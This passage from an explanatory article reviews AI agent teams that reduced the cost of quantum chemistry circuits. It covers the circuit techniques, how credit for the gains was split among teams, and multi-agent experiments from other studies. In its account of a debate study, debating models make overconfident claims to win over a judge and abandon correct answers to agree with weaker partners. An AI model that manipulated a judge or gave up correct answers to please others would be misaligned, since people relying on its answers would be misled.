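Much of the fall in λ, however, seems to come from a difference in the size of the simulated box. The specification uses a box 44 ångströms wide, which is about 83 bohr. (The bohr is the atomic unit of length, about 0.053 nanometers.) For this molecule, Pocrnic and colleagues' formula for λ becomes approximately

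λ = 116,700 × 255/(4L) + 3π² × 2¹⁴ × 187/L²,

where L is the width of the box in bohr. The first part comes from the electric forces and the second from kinetic energy. If L is 44, the formula gives 216,000 hartree, the published value. If L is 83, it gives only about 103,000, because the same number of grid points is spread over a wider box. Points that are farther apart allow neither such strong forces nor such high momenta.

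The published λ therefore appears to have been calculated for a box 44 bohr wide, while the agents' circuit simulates one 44 ångströms wide. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute their lower λ partly to evaluating it at 44 ångströms, but they kept the published value for the baseline.

If both circuits used the wider box and the baseline's step were otherwise unchanged, the reduction would still be substantial, at about 3.9×. Most of it would come from the three changes to the walk step, and the rest mainly from shifting the interaction energies by a constant to reduce λ, which Pocrnic and colleagues had already done in a simpler form. The Lean proof of the new circuit's cost is unaffected.

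Neither circuit is ready to run on a quantum computer, because nobody has yet calculated the angles for the rotations between walk steps.

### Cytochrome P450

The cytochrome P450 circuit estimates energies of Compound I, the short-lived form of the enzyme that reacts with a drug. Researchers have been reducing the computing resources this calculation needs for several years. Caesura and colleagues collected earlier resource estimates for the same model, which has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals, and the first rows of the table show two of them.

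| Circuit | λ (hartree) | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor hypercontraction | 388.9 | 1,434 | 7.8 × 10⁹ |
| The same with symmetry shifts (Caesura and colleagues) | 130.9 | 999 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| Spectral amplification, as published | 32.8 | 1,150 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Spectral amplification, strengthened baseline | 31.2 | 481 | 5.7 × 10⁸ |
| Agents' circuit | 30.3 | 333 | 3.3 × 10⁸ |

(For the agents' circuit, the last column is the number of T gates divided by four.)

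Most of the earlier progress came from lowering λ. Spectral amplification, the method behind the baseline, rewrites H so that the low energies lie close to the edge of the range the circuit can represent. The cosine in the energy formula is nearly flat there, so a small change in energy makes a large change in phase, which is easier to measure. The effective λ is

√(g(2Λ − g)),

where Λ is half the width of the range and g is a limit on how far the energies can be from its edge. For the agents' circuit, Λ is 97.4 hartree and g is 4.8, which gives 30.3. A better upper limit on the molecule's lowest energy makes g smaller, which is how the 3,000-arrangement state described earlier saved 3% of the walk steps.

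To build the baseline, the researchers first corrected the mismatch between two Hamiltonians in the published estimate, which had made g about 0.6 hartree too large. This removed about 5% of the steps. They then shortened each stored rotation angle from 15 bits to 13 without losing accuracy, and loaded the 57 angles in three batches of 19 so the batches could share qubits. Batching takes more gates but far fewer qubits.

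#### Replacing a table with a row of qubits

With the Hamiltonian fixed, the agents could do little to lower λ, so they worked on the walk step. Each step selects a term of the Hamiltonian in superposition. The term acts on a particular mixture of the 58 orbitals, and the circuit uses 57 rotations to turn that mixture into a single orbital. It then applies the term and reverses the rotations. Each mixture needs its own set of rotation angles.

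In the baseline, a binary number identifies the selected mixture. The circuit uses it to look up the angles in a table and writes them, one batch at a time, into a register of 19 × 13 = 247 qubits. Lookups by binary number take many T gates because the circuit has to use AND operations to find the matching entry again for each batch.

A one-hot register has one qubit for each option, and only the selected option's qubit is 1. Suppose there are four mixtures, A to D, and one bit of an angle should be 1 for A and C. The circuit can get that bit by combining qubits A and C with CNOT gates, which don't add to the T-gate count. Building the one-hot register takes T gates, but the circuit can then read every bit of every angle from it without another lookup.

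The disadvantage of a pure one-hot register is that it needs more qubits. This Hamiltonian has 261 mixtures for the forces between electrons and 58 for the rest of the energy, so the register would need 319 qubits, more than the 247 it would replace. Shirobokov and colleagues report that Caesura and colleagues had judged the pure form slightly worse than the existing design for this reason and had suggested mixing one-hot and binary codes.

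In the agents' circuit, each one-hot qubit stands for a pair of mixtures, and one extra qubit records which of the two it is. The circuit also splits the 58 additional mixtures between the two sets of rotations in each walk step. The register then needs only 145 qubits, and building it takes 296 T gates.

Choosing within a pair takes one AND operation per bit of an angle. The baseline already used one AND per bit to switch rotations on and off. The agents found a formula that does both with a single AND per bit, plus one more AND per rotation. This reduces the T gates needed for the rotations and their angles from 37,688 to 23,636 per step.

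The agents used a similar mixture to prepare the weights of the terms, combining a 126-qubit one-hot register with a five-bit binary number. A lookup in this preparation takes 390 T gates instead of 1,968. These two uses account for 96% of the T gates saved per step. Removing the 247-qubit angle register accounts for most of the reduction from 481 qubits to 333.

#### Smaller savings

One of the smaller changes concerns spin. The baseline applies its rotations only to the orbitals for one spin direction. To handle electrons with the other spin, it swaps 58 pairs of qubits before and after the rotations.

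In the right basis, swapping two qubits flips the sign of one of their four basis states and leaves the other three unchanged. A block of 58 swaps therefore amounts to a single sign flip, which the circuit applies if an odd number of the pairs are in that state. Computing whether the number is odd takes as many T gates as one block of swaps, but the circuit can use the result for two blocks. This halves the T gates for the swaps from 928 to 464.

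The circuit also uses idle qubits as extra workspace. It prepares the 16-qubit register that will hold the measured energy in stages, so during most of the run each walk step can use 11 of those qubits. A step then takes 27,402 T gates, compared with 45,800 in the baseline (leaving out reflections and some control operations in both). By the last 127 steps, the register needs all 16 qubits and a step takes 37,642 T gates, but those steps are too small a part of the run to affect the total much.

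The new circuit has 1.67 times fewer T gates per step, 1.44 times fewer qubits and 3% fewer steps, which together give the reported 2.49× reduction. The researchers' baseline included the shorter angles, another suggestion from Caesura and colleagues. If the researchers had also worked out the mixed encoding for the baseline, the reported reduction would have been much smaller.

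## How much the exchange between teams contributed

Shirobokov and colleagues write that their best circuits came from collaboration across teams. To estimate how much the exchange contributed, they classified each verified improvement in the three scientific simulations by the source of its new idea. On average, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files, and 24% from conferences.

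The share from other teams varies widely across the three simulations. The paper gives this share for fusion and cytochrome P450, and the photochemistry figure can be calculated from the average.

| Simulation | Ideas from other teams | Ideas from within the team | Overall reduction in Q × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 13% | 87% | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry | about 41% | about 59% | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 63% | 37% | 2.49× |
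| Average | 39% | 61% | |

Other teams' ideas accounted for the largest share of the reduction on the problem where the overall reduction was smallest. With only three problems, this could be chance, but you wouldn't expect this pattern if the exchange had driven the biggest gains.

### How the researchers calculated the shares

The percentages are shares of the reduction in the logarithm of the cost, so teams that cut the cost by the same factor get equal credit. Suppose a circuit costs 100, Team A halves that to 50, and Team B halves it again to 25. Each halving lowers the logarithm by log 2, and the total reduction is log 4 = log 2 + log 2, so each team gets half the credit. If the shares were based on the cost itself, Team A would get two-thirds of the credit (50 of the total reduction of 75) just for going first.

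Logarithmic credit works well when savings multiply, for example when one team reduces the qubits and another the T gates. It works less well for changes to different parts of a walk step, because those savings add. If a step has 100 gates and two changes each remove 40, the first takes it from 100 to 60 and the second from 60 to 20. The second change gets 68% of the credit, although both removed the same number of gates.

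In the photochemistry search, too, how much credit one idea gets depends partly on when the teams found it. Copying the selected particles' coordinates instead of swapping them gave the search's largest single reduction in computing resources, 34%. It saves about 21,700 T gates per step, which is 24% of the T gates in the baseline's step but would be 42% of those in a step that already had all the other improvements.

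The researchers counted only gains made while both the wiki and the conferences were active, so the 39% doesn't apply directly to the overall reductions in the table, which include earlier gains.

They also gave the three simulations equal weight, so cytochrome P450 counts as much as fusion despite its much smaller reduction. Weighting each simulation by the logarithm of its overall reduction would lower the share from other teams to roughly 32%. (This is only a rough figure, because the overall reductions include the earlier gains.)

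### How ideas moved between teams

Seven teams took part in the photochemistry search. Team 1 held the first record, and the lead then passed between teams eight times. Three teams contributed ideas that are still in the final circuit. Other teams' improvements held the record until a better design replaced them.

At a conference, Team 1 proposed copying coordinates. Team 2 then refined and proved the idea. A similar exchange led to the new way of calculating 1/r. Together these two changes account for nearly two-thirds of the T gates saved in each walk step, so the conferences contributed to central parts of the design for this problem.

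The contribution in the fusion example is much smaller. The joint effort described earlier cut the shared workspace register from 288 to 231 qubits, and it shrank to 210 in later records. (The shared pool in the final circuit has 213 qubits, so a later change may have added a few back.) The drop from 288 to 210 qubits accounts for less than 1% of the reduction in fusion, measured on a logarithmic scale.

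Teams also passed on partial work. One team proved helper lemmas in Lean, a second team imported them, and a third reused them in its own fusion circuit. A proof on the wiki that a proposed shortcut fails stopped two proposals from other teams. The shares can't include that benefit, since avoiding a dead end saves time but doesn't lower the cost of any circuit.

### Whether the exchange caused the gains

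The case histories are good evidence that teams used one another's work. They are weaker evidence of how much worse the teams would have done without it, and the shares could be too high or too low.

These figures may be too low because they depend only on where the new idea came from. If a team took another team's circuit from the wiki and added an idea of its own, the gain apparently counted as within-team, even though the team would otherwise have had to build the rest of the circuit itself. For *CORAL*, the shared-memory system described earlier, the count was based on whose code each new record started from. In a task to make a small program run faster, 66% of new records started from another agent's code. Counting this way would probably raise the exchange's share in photochemistry above 41%, given how often the lead changed teams.

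The shares may be too high because an idea from another team gets full credit even if the team that used it would soon have found it alone. This could have happened often, since all the large runs used the same model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and every team on a problem had the same specification. Once an idea was on the wiki, nobody could observe how long the other teams would have taken to find it themselves.

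The researchers also assigned the credit after the search. They acknowledge that credit is often hard to divide, because one proof may combine a team's own ideas with material from the wiki and the conferences. They don't give a rule for dividing it in such cases.

The paper reports no comparison with isolated teams that had the same amount of computing, which is the biggest gap in its evidence. Seven teams can try more designs than one, so the best of their seven results would usually beat a typical single team's result even if the teams never communicated. Some of the apparent benefit of collaboration could therefore come from running more agents.

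### Experiments that found little or no benefit

Other researchers have made such comparisons, mostly on shorter tasks, and often found that cooperation did not help. *PACE* (2026) pools eight studies that compared groups of agents with stronger baselines than a single attempt, such as repeated independent answers or a single agent with the same budget. In 352 of 474 comparisons (74%), the group was no more accurate than the baseline. On average, its accuracy was about four percentage points lower.

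*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces as it works). The single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela's theoretical explanation is that a message between agents can lose information about the original problem but can't add any, so one agent that makes perfect use of its context has an advantage. They expect groups to become competitive when a single agent can't use its context well, which could matter for the quantum project because its long proof files strained the agents' context limits.

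Dividing an agent's work into roles doesn't necessarily help either. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With equal numbers of model calls, the team's score improved by 0.112 and the single agent's by 0.097, a difference well within the noise. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only tied with the single agent.

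Learning from others also takes up part of the token budget. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), each agent drew on the same budget to choose a peer, interpret that peer's methods, and act. The agents built on one another's skills, but as a population they did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

*The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to scientific research. The agents proposed formulas to fit a few data points, with a total of 50 model calls per problem. Splitting the calls among ten independent agents, instead of giving them all to one, lowered the error about fivefold when averaged on a logarithmic scale. A minority of large gains pulled that average up, and the median improvement was only a factor of about 1.3. Communication added no clear benefit. Five agents arranged in a ring, each reading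 the previous agent's latest answer, did worse than five independent agents on 75 of 100 problems. Their error was about twice as large by the same kind of average, but the median difference was only about 2%. When each agent could read all the others' answers, the results were too uncertain to show whether communication helped or hurt.

The ring also produced fewer distinct kinds of formula, with a median of two per problem, compared with 8.5 for the independent agents. This fits the concern that sharing draws agents toward the same design, but Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between variety and the final score.

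How a team chose its final answer also mattered. When teams had to choose from the last round instead of from everything they had produced, agents that read all the others' answers did worse on average than agents that worked independently. The quantum wiki avoids this problem by keeping the best verified circuit until a better one replaces it.

### Why debates fail

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trace many of the poor results to the agents' goals. They had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers and scored the pairs from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to catching every error.

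When the debaters had to defend opposing answers, they misread the task and made overconfident claims to win over the judge. A debate between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.9, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.2. When the debaters had to reach agreement, strong models sometimes gave up correct answers to match weaker partners.

In a third arrangement, the debaters were asked to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points. When the two models were about equally capable, this arrangement scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the stronger model working alone. It also beat repeated answers from one model using the same number of tokens. The gain shrank when one of the two models was much weaker.

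The quantum conferences had some protection against both kinds of failure, because no claim counted as a result until it passed the verifier. But Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of their cooperative arrangement to its use of different models, which tend to make different mistakes. The quantum teams all used the same model, so most of their variety had to come from their prompts, tools and organization.

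### Experiments in which sharing helped

The strongest evidence for sharing comes from Park and colleagues, whose agents worked for long periods and could measure their progress. On a benchmark of unfamiliar games, a team of five communicating agents used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent ones, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team to match its final success rate. None of the 64 agents that tried one of the games alone solved it, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

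The benefit was uneven. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and below about 400,000 tokens per agent, independent agents did better because coordination used up effort before it improved results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks where agents may not be able to tell which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

In *CORAL*'s comparison, four agents with shared memory also beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks. But the team and the independent runs may not have done equal amounts of work. On the program-speed task, the four-agent team made 596 scored attempts, while a single-agent run made 56. Notes also helped an agent working alone, whose program took 1,350 processor cycles with them and 1,601 without. Some of a wiki's value may therefore come from keeping good records, even if no other agent reads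 them.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a similar test in which agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. The full system reduced the error from 0.998 to 0.9777, and isolated agents reduced it to 0.9833. But the full system ran 71 experiments and the isolated agents only 50, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of running more experiments either.

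The exchange plausibly helped, because the quantum project's verified resource requirements and reusable proofs make it more like the successful cases than the failures. But none of these experiments is evidence that the exchange helped by 39%.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out, researchers could run the same search under five conditions, each with the same model, specification, starting circuit and total number of tokens:

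- teams with both the wiki and conferences
- teams with only the wiki
- teams with only conferences
- isolated teams, with the best verified circuit among them as the result
- one team with the entire budget

The token count would have to include the tokens agents use to read notes and write posts. The first four conditions would also need the same mix of team setups, so that a good setup in one group isn't mistaken for a benefit of sharing. Each condition would need several runs, because one lucky idea can determine the result of a search. The researchers should compare the conditions at several points during the search, since isolated teams might lead early and fall behind later.

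Cytochrome P450 would be the best place to start, because other teams' ideas had the largest share there. Suppose the 63% applied to the whole search and no team could have replaced the ideas it got from others. Teams without any exchange would then achieve only

2.49^0.37 ≈ 1.4

times lower cost, instead of 2.49 times. If they came close to 2.49, most of the shared ideas would have been ones they could find themselves. The same calculation for fusion gives about 8.6 instead of 11.8, a smaller gap that would take more runs to detect.

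Outside groups could try this with less compute by using the arcsine problem, where a kickmix test takes seconds. That would test whether exchanging designs helps, but it would provide little evidence about exchanging Lean proofs, which take far more work to produce and may be the most useful thing the quantum teams shared.
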